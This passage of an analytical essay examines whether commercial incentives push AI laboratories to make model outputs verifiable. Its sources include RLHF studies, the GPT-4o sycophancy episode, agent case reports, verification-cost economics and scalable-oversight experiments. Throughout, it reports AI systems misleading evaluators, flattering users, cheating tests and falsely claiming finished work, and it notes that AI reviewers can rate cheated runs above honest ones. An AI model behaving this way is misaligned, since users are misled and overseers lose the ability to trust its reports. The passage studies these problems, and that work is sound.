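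The decline depends on the assumption that raters slightly prefer reports with hidden errors. If they were indifferent, sound reports would level off at 80 percent and reports with hidden errors at 20 percent, and training would never make the model worse. But nearly all the remaining errors would still be hidden, because training on approval leaves behind the errors raters miss, whether or not they prefer the reports that contain them.

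The last column matters most for the economic argument. If buyers notice the same errors as raters, their chance of noticing an error falls from 62.5 percent to 11 percent after mild training, even though nobody has tried to hide anything. The laboratory's own training therefore partly determines the detection probability in the seller's calculation, and ordinary work to improve quality lowers it.

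The example is invented, and it leaves out some things that would help. Buyers sometimes know more than raters, and laboratories combine approval with other signals. OpenAI has described rewarding its models for correctness, safety and agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, as well as for answers that users like.

### An experiment and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF misleads real people. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests (34 on average).

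The researchers trained two small open models of about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they built a simulated rater. It approved any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written 2.4 simple tests on average to check a program. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human evaluators, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves.

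Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

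| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated rater | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540).

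The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models persuaded them. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, starting in favour of A and ending in favour of B. After training, its arguments were consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model made up passages with dollar figures for the economic benefit, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

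The programming model had learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8 percent, but the evaluator still accepted the trained model's program. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so people stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. It made fewer of the common mistakes that programmers look for first.

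When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy rose and it misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF models.

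The reading result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe examining the original code to build on it and finding that their retrained models gave the same letter as the answer about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. The code was cutting each story off after a few hundred tokens. By their estimate, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. A model in that position cannot learn to answer correctly, because it lacks the facts and the reward model cannot check its answers, so the training could improve only its persuasiveness.

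Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed around 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Their repair does not settle what caused the original result, though. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model and new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text clearly explains why the original model failed to learn, but the change of model or instructions may have done more than restoring the text to remove the pattern. They also repeated only one of the two reading set-ups and did not rerun the human study. On programming, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the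 problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they did not retrain that model.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since people with only a few minutes cannot check a long text either. Their paper did not mention that the information was missing, and Chandna and colleagues reasonably conclude that the experiment provides little evidence about how often *standard* RLHF produces misleading models. The numbers in the table are poor estimates of what happens in a laboratory with competent engineers.

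The dispute is still informative about superhuman tasks because it shows how much depends on what the judge can see. Accuracy improved when the reward model was given the story and so had the information to judge the task. On a superhuman task, the judge is closer to the reward model without the story. But an AI system doing such a task would have the information the judge lacks, and might be right more often because of it. Neither experiment combined a well-informed model with an uninformed judge, which would best test whether appearance diverges from quality.

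Other studies have found that surface features win approval for flawed answers. Wen and colleagues cite two from 2023, one by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo on assertive-sounding answers and one by Samia Kabir and colleagues on long-winded answers to programming questions. Models can learn such preferences in training. In another 2023 experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from votes on the question site Stack Exchange, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

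### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but they attribute it to feedback from users rather than paid raters. Raters get instructions and usually have no stake in the answer, while users who click a thumbs-up icon are often reacting to what the answer says about them.

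The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of the chatbot's memory of a user and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

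OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The model generally did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because users in a small trial seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

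The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Early use led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions on Sunday as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good.

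This single product decision comes close to illustrating the argument's first two premises. The laboratory trained on users' approval, and approval rose while the product got worse. The laboratory then gave that approval more weight than the judgment of the people who had noticed the problem.

The episode also supports the opposite view, that market pressure can correct bad training. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. The press covered the story, and OpenAI withdrew the update even though it had done well in the company's own trial. OpenAI began the reversal three days after completing the release, without a regulator's intervention, and changed its testing as well as the model. The market would need little help if bad training were always discovered this quickly.

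GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to notice. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted the chatbot telling someone that he was divine and chosen. Even people who have never used ChatGPT can see what is wrong with that. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and in a crowd that size some will notice such a fault and show it to others. A flawed assumption about a market in 2040, in a report that a company bought, would not spread in the same way, because people who saw a screenshot of it would be no more able to spot the error than the company was.

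Public complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring also prompted the correction, after thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the user trial had both given misleading results. The episode shows that a laboratory will act quickly when embarrassed, as Akash had predicted in 2023. But OpenAI's account gives no figures for cancelled subscriptions, so it doesn't establish whether customers punished the company financially.

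### The agreement that users like

A milder form of the same fault is harder to see. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on requests for personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. When given statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time.

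To measure the effect on users, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to agree about as often as commercial models do, and another to agree less.

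In the live conversations, people who had a single exchange with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Even so, participants rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

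In a preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covers two of the three experiments and 1,604 participants, the difference in rated quality was 9 percent in both experiments. Few users would switch chatbots over a difference that small, but a laboratory that trained on such ratings could still amplify it, as happened with the 60-to-40 preference in the strategy-report example.

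Warmth of tone does not explain the influence on people's judgment. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a friendly, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they would make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from a person made no significant difference either. Agreement had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which is a problem for buyers, who go to an outside adviser partly for objectivity.

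Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers may have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because the feature that does harm also brings people back. Their evidence is ratings and stated intentions after one session. Nobody in the experiments paid for anything, and a person whose friendships suffer over a year of bad advice may come to trust the chatbot less. The standard of correctness is also weaker than in the reading and programming tasks, since a vote on Reddit can be wrong. But the researchers also observe that with personal questions, including many that have nothing to do with quarrels, neither users nor developers can easily tell from a single reply whether the model is being sycophantic. Seeing the pattern requires many replies and something to compare them to, which an ordinary customer doesn't have.

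### Work that only looks finished

Companies increasingly buy finished work from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Here, the fault comparable to flattery in conversation is work that looks more complete than it is.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. His account is one practitioner's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they oversold their results, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they had stopped early. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project and did not say so in its write-up. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It tended to skip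 the difficult parts, where a failure would have been obvious if it had tried.

The problem was worst on large and difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary software engineering, and when a program could not easily check the result. Greenblatt's impression was that the models' ability to make their work *seem* good was improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially in areas that are hard to check. He suspects the cause is how laboratories grade such tasks in training. Having a second copy of the AI review the work helped, but runs in which the AI had cheated and overstated its results could look better to the reviewer than honest ones.

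Greenblatt pushes models to their limits and leaves them running on their own for long periods, so he expects typical users who work closely with the AI on ordinary code to see these problems much less often. He often could not tell whether a failure came from bad incentives or from lack of ability. He had not seen these models tell a clear and obviously deliberate lie. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding system was less prone to overselling, though less competent on loosely specified tasks.

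Bowkis and colleagues also cite results that two laboratories published for newer models on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 percent of samples. Impossible tasks are a special case, chosen because any claim of success on them must be false. Both laboratories looked for this behaviour and published what they found, which counts against the idea that they have no interest in it.

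Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost completely gone. These faults get in the way of commercial use, and laboratories want to fix them. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. He was "somewhat skeptical", though not sure, that commercial incentives alone would fix the versions that are harder to measure.

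### Why reviewers may miss an AI's errors more often than a person's

People also make mistakes that their reviewers miss, and companies have long bought strategy advice from consultants without being able to check it. If AI errors were no harder to catch than human ones, the problem would not be new. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to think that AI errors are harder to catch. Their paper is about AI agents that do safety research for laboratories, but most of the reasoning also applies to work that a customer buys.

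Their first reason is the selection effect in the strategy-report example. Consultants also learn what clients like, and junior staff learn what gets past a partner. But a consultant gets a few hundred such lessons in a career and has other ways to learn what is true. RLHF adjusts a model directly towards approval, using far more examples than any person could get through.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for scheming in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to that model. This reason is weaker than the others, because strange mistakes can also be obvious, and reviewers can learn to check for a new kind after seeing it a few times.

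Some future AI work may rest on concepts or chains of reasoning that people cannot follow, and more time or care would not help a reviewer check it. This is a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch. They expect that to change as laboratories give models harder tasks.

The last of the four is that one model's mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose ten research papers each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the chances are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being false, all ten will be wrong 20 percent of the time. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they differ in training and temperament, while copies of one model share their training data and everything they learned from it. Bowkis and colleagues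 add in their introduction that an AI can produce far more research than people can, so reviewers have more shared assumptions to miss and less time to look for them.

This can also happen to a buyer who orders no research papers. The company with the fifteen-year strategy might ask the same model for a market forecast, a competitor analysis and a financial plan, and be reassured that all three agree. Ordering one of them from a rival laboratory's model would be a better check, as long as the two models had not learned the same mistake from similar data and raters.

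## Which outputs can be checked, and at what cost

Buyers may decide not to look for the errors that training leaves behind, even when they could find them, because looking costs money. Running a program takes seconds, while checking a long mathematical proof can take specialists months. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI does more and more work cheaply but people still have to check it. The firm that uses the AI, usually a laboratory's customer, decides whether to check. That decision affects the detection probability, since a buyer who doesn't look for errors will rarely find any.

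### The price of a check

In the model, every task has two costs. The cost to automate, $c_A$, is what a firm pays to have AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The firm uses AI when $c_A$ is lower than the wage $w$ it would pay a person. The cost to verify is

$$c_H = \frac{w \times t_{fb}}{S}.$$

Here $w$ is the wage of the expert who checks the output, $t_{fb}$ is the feedback time (how long it takes to find out whether the output was right), and $S$ is the expert's accumulated experience. Experience lowers the cost $c_H$ because an experienced expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting for it. The firm checks the output if $c_H$ is below its verification budget $B$, the most it would pay to check that task.

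Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, expertise is 1 and the budget is $500. An output that proves right or wrong within half an hour costs $50 to check. One that takes 2,000 hours, about a working year, costs $200,000. The firm can afford to check any output with a feedback time under five hours.

Hiring a better expert doesn't necessarily help. If expertise doubles but the wage rises to $250 an hour, the half-hour check costs $62.50, more than before, and the five-hour limit falls to four. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease", and it occurs only when pay rises faster than expertise. At $150 an hour, the better expert would do the half-hour check for $37.50.

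The formula prices an hour of waiting the same as an hour of work, although nobody pays an expert to watch a strategy for a year. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that whoever approves an output is answerable for it until the truth is known. The $200,000 is therefore better understood as a rough price for accepting that responsibility than as a bill for labour. Even so, the formula merges two different difficulties: the time it takes to read an output and the time it takes for its results to appear. More readers could share the work of checking a long proof, but they could not make a strategy's results arrive sooner.

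Tasks fall into four regimes, depending on whether each cost is above or below its limit. The numbers below are invented. They describe an economy with 100 tasks, where AI can do 70 of the tasks more cheaply than people can, and people can afford to check 60 of the 100.

| | Firms can afford the check | Firms cannot afford the check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: 45 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 tasks |
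| **AI is not cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone: 15 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 15 tasks |

The *verifiable share* is the proportion of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone, here 45 percent. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, or 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points. This gap understates the danger, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. The danger comes from the 25 tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, and the gap subtracts from these the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but AI cannot yet do cheaply.

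If AI improved until it was cheap enough to use for all 100 tasks, but people could still check only 60, both zones would grow, the Safe Industrial Zone to 60 tasks and the Runaway Risk Zone to 40.

Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive, because people build expertise by doing routine work that firms are now handing to AI. In a simplified version of their model, halving the time people spend on such work and on deliberate practice eventually halves their expertise, which doubles the cost of every check at a given wage. As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues finding a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer expert checkers later, but it is too early to tell from an employment figure, and simulated practice might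 make up some of the loss.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has calibrated it to data. Catalini and colleagues take the wage and the budget as given, and expertise has no natural unit. Their central result, that what AI can do outgrows people's capacity to check it, follows largely from assuming that computing power keeps growing while checking stays tied to human experience. They also assume that unchecked AI work adds nothing to useful output, although much of it may be correct. The model is useful for sorting outputs and seeing what would make a check affordable, but it cannot predict how much unchecked work firms will use.

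### Why skipping the check can pay

A firm that cannot afford to check an AI's work would often lose money by giving the job back to a person. Suppose a person does a job without error for $1,000. An AI does it for $50 but makes a serious error 2 percent of the time, and a check that would catch the error costs $1,500. Each error does $100,000 of damage, of which $20,000 falls on the firm and the rest on other people.

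| Option | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the job | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| AI does it and the firm checks | $1,550 | $1,550 |
| AI does it and nobody checks | $450 | $2,050 |

The firm's most profitable option is the worst one for society as a whole. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would hire the person. Competition makes this worse, because rivals that skip the check can charge less than a firm that pays for it. Catalini and colleagues call the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because unchecked work looks just like good work until it fails.

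Some checks, however, are not worth doing. If an error did only $20,000 of damage, all of it to the firm, unchecked AI would cost $450 in total, less than the $1,500 price of checking it.

A laboratory loses no revenue when a customer could have found an error but sensibly chose not to look, just as it loses none when the customer could never have found it. Detectable errors can therefore go unpunished too. However, the firm in the example would pay for a reliable check that cost less than $400, which is what errors cost it on average. A laboratory that could make its outputs that cheap to check could sell this as a feature, provided customers could tell that the check worked.

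Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose outputs a person can check in seconds. If buyers chose these products because they could check the outputs, laboratories lose sales when outputs are hard to check. But early models were also better at short tasks, so the pattern is weak evidence that buyers wanted outputs they could check.

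### Code that compiles and proofs that a computer can check

How hard code is to check depends on what the buyer needs to know. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, reports certain mistakes within milliseconds, so it is easy to verify that a program compiles. But the compiler misses many other mistakes, and it may be hard to verify that the program is secure. Catalini and colleagues imagine software that passes all of its functional tests but contains a vulnerability deep in the components it relies on, which stays invisible until something triggers it.

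Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because a proof can be easy or hard to check depending on how it is written. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for other mathematicians to read, but they can also formalise a proof by writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Major results typically need months or years of expert review before mathematicians accept them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, in *Our First Proof submissions*, and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without such review.

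On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

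OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Lean catches sign errors as long as the formal proof covers the step where they occur. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. But most of the proofs had no Lean verification, which worried him, and he expected some of those to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

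Specialists have to check those proofs, and bad writing slows them down. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If a specialist needed two working weeks for each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 29 years of full-time work. Specialists also have to decide what is worth reading. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

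Even after Lean has checked a proof, independent mathematicians still have to assess the result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. But these tasks take much less work than following a long proof line by line.

Formalising a proof can itself be fairly quick. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A month earlier, OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean formalisation of every result. The proportion of results with a formalisation fell to 42 percent when the number of results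 grew into the hundreds. OpenAI has promised to add more formalisations, so the backlog may shrink. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

### Reviewing three times as much code

Software companies use human reviewers as well as compilers to check code. Before a change is merged into the product, the developer submits it as a "pull request" and a colleague reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company when AI began writing most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

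The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

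Reviewers were still doing more work than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people commented on about 39 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier ones, and people commented on about 65 of them and left 99 unreviewed. Reviewers were therefore doing a larger number of careful reviews, while about nine times as many changes received no human review. Although people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes, the company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month over the last nine months of the study.

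It also caused no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that such short-term measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. These results could mean that the AI wrote good code, that the automated reviewers caught its mistakes, or that the mistakes take longer than two weeks to surface.

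Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more human comments. The volume of code seems to have reduced review of all changes, whether or not AI wrote them. These findings come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them, so other companies may respond differently.

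### Research and long-run strategy

Reviewers of scientific papers used to treat the writing as a quick first test, because a long, polished manuscript suggested months of effort and clear prose suggested clear thinking. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that this test no longer works because anyone can now use AI to produce competent academic prose at any length. The paper proposes reforms to peer review and does not measure how much reviewers relied on polish. If its argument is right, AI has made research harder to check, even where the science itself is no harder than before.

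The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on whether AI could safely take over alignment research, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. On "number-go-up" tasks, success is measured by a number, such as a benchmark score. In normal science, researchers can test claims by experiment, and he thinks people have a pretty good record of judging such work. Reviewers of conceptual research can often do little except think about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. He notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

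A company can eventually judge a fifteen-year strategy by how much money it made, as in a number-go-up task, but Carlsmith points out that such distant results take a long time to arrive and provide few examples to learn from. By the formula, verifying the strategy would cost about $3 million at $100 an hour. A large company might well pay that, but it would still have to wait fifteen years for an answer, and even then it could not easily tell bad advice from bad luck. Much of the strategy report falls into what Catalini and colleagues call a structural blind spot, where no budget would be enough, as opposed to an economic one, where a check costs more than the firm will pay.

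People often trust work they cannot check because they know something about how it was produced, which the cost formula leaves out. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader can examine the book itself or consider who wrote it and how. Colleagues usually have good evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to get things right, and Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. The same report might therefore need a more thorough check if it came from an AI than from a consultant with a known record.

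Carlsmith expects a lot of effort to go into overcoming the difficulties of evaluating AI work, because they hold back the automation of many profitable activities, including AI research itself. He finds this somewhat reassuring, and it contradicts the claim that laboratories will provide too little oversight. But he also notes that mistakes may matter less in commercial fields, that the solutions may come too late, and that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything companies need for their products. The first of these limits is the most relevant to revenue, because a method good enough for customers who can tolerate some errors may not be good enough where a single error would be a disaster.

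### Does bad work give itself away?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought most work needs no such evaluation, because bad work fails and people notice. For example, code written to pass its tests without doing its job fails when someone uses it, and a company with a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. The commenter made an exception for designing a bridge, where failure is distant and catastrophic.

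In the commenter's thought experiment, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises it a reward if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner waits a year before giving the reward, while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. The owner never has to judge the business decisions themselves. Carlsmith had argued that it would be difficult to train an AI on such distant results, and the commenter replied that people reached the Moon without having trained on Moon landings.

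This is the strongest objection to the argument about laboratories so far, because it makes the buyer's inability to judge an output in advance much less important. It holds for much commercial work. How widely it applies depends on whether failures appear quickly and whether people can trace them to the AI and still fix them.

| Failure | When it shows | Can people trace it? | Can they put it right? |
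|---|---|---|---|
| A website crashes after an AI changes its code | Minutes | Usually | Yes |
| A published proof contains an error | A day to several years | Yes | Mostly |
| Software contains a hidden security hole | Months or years | Often | Not after an attack |
| An AI tutor gives students answers instead of making them think | Years | Rarely | Partly |
| A fifteen-year strategy rests on a false assumption | A decade or more | Rarely | Rarely |
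| A bridge collapses because of a design flaw | Years | Usually | No |

These entries are rough judgments, and publicity can expose a failure sooner than its place in the table implies. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was found within a day because the release was public and attracted expert attention.

Delay weakens the penalty even when the failure is certain to be discovered. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $1 million of revenue lost in fifteen years is worth about $239,000 today. If the buyer has an even chance of tracing the failure to the report, the expected loss is about $120,000. That is equivalent to a 12 percent chance of immediate detection. The seller of strategy reports in the earlier example needed a 50 percent chance to break even on better oversight. The $120,000 figure also overstates the penalty, since the managers who chose the supplier may have left by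 then.

Companies can still learn from failures that appear late. Zillow, an American property company, used a pricing model to buy houses, and its home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after the model systematically overvalued them. As the objection predicts, the company bore much of the loss and could see where it came from, but not in time to avoid buying the houses. Catalini told Seb Murray, writing for MIT Sloan, that skipping verification creates "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes", using programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. If so, the company that He and colleagues studied may not yet know the full consequences of its unreviewed code.

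When harms are diffuse, people may never notice them. Catalini and colleagues describe an AI tutor that keeps students satisfied by giving them answers, so they learn less. The tutor would keep getting excellent satisfaction scores. Parents might see weaker exam results years later, but would have trouble separating the tutor's effect from that of the school, the child or the phone.

The billion-dollar thought experiment has a similar weakness. The owner's year of investigation catches only wrongdoing that comes to light within that year, so an AI trained on many such rewards would learn to avoid that kind of wrongdoing but could continue the rest. RLHF can likewise leave in place errors that raters miss. The commenter expected the method to work for business and science but not for alignment. An owner can withhold the reward after an investment fails, but not after an AI has taken control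 of it.

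## How oversight beyond human raters works and how it is tested

If an error would surface late or never, someone has to catch it before the customer relies on the work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time working on alignment at OpenAI, Jan Leike used a graph to explain why this gets harder as AI improves. The difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays level. Leike expected RLHF to start failing roughly where the two lines cross.

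Scalable oversight is meant to help people check harder work than they could unaided, and it relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. A programmer may miss a function that mishandles negative numbers in a long program, but if an AI points to the function and gives an input that breaks it, she can confirm the bug in a minute. Leike thinks evaluation is also easier in many other fields, including academic research, and compares it to sport, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play. He concedes some exceptions, such as telling a genuine signature from a forgery. He also doubts that anyone has a good way to work out which economic policy is right, and a fifteen-year business strategy is closer to economic policy than to sport in this respect.

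### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads a task and another model's answer, then lists possible flaws in the answer. A person then checks the list instead of searching the whole answer.

In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described how OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs. People inserted a bug into ChatGPT's answer to a coding question and recorded what it was, and the company used RLHF to train a model to point out such flaws. The critic missed significantly fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. Leike estimated that getting the same improvement from a bigger model would have taken about 30 times as much computing power. But the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. In a harder test, people judged whether programs written by a model were correct, without running them. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the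 difference was not statistically significant. Leike considered the result inconclusive and hoped that a critic built on a stronger model would have a clearer effect.

Stronger models seem to help weaker ones judge answers under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming problems or logic puzzles and defend its answers. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of the five pairings of models, adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing the defence alone, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The first critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added no measurable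 improvement, so the method can work with fairly little computation.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a critic is useful only when the judge can and does check its objections. Critics also report flaws that don't exist, as Elasky and colleagues note from earlier research. A buyer who receives twenty alleged errors in a strategy report therefore has to pay someone to investigate them all.

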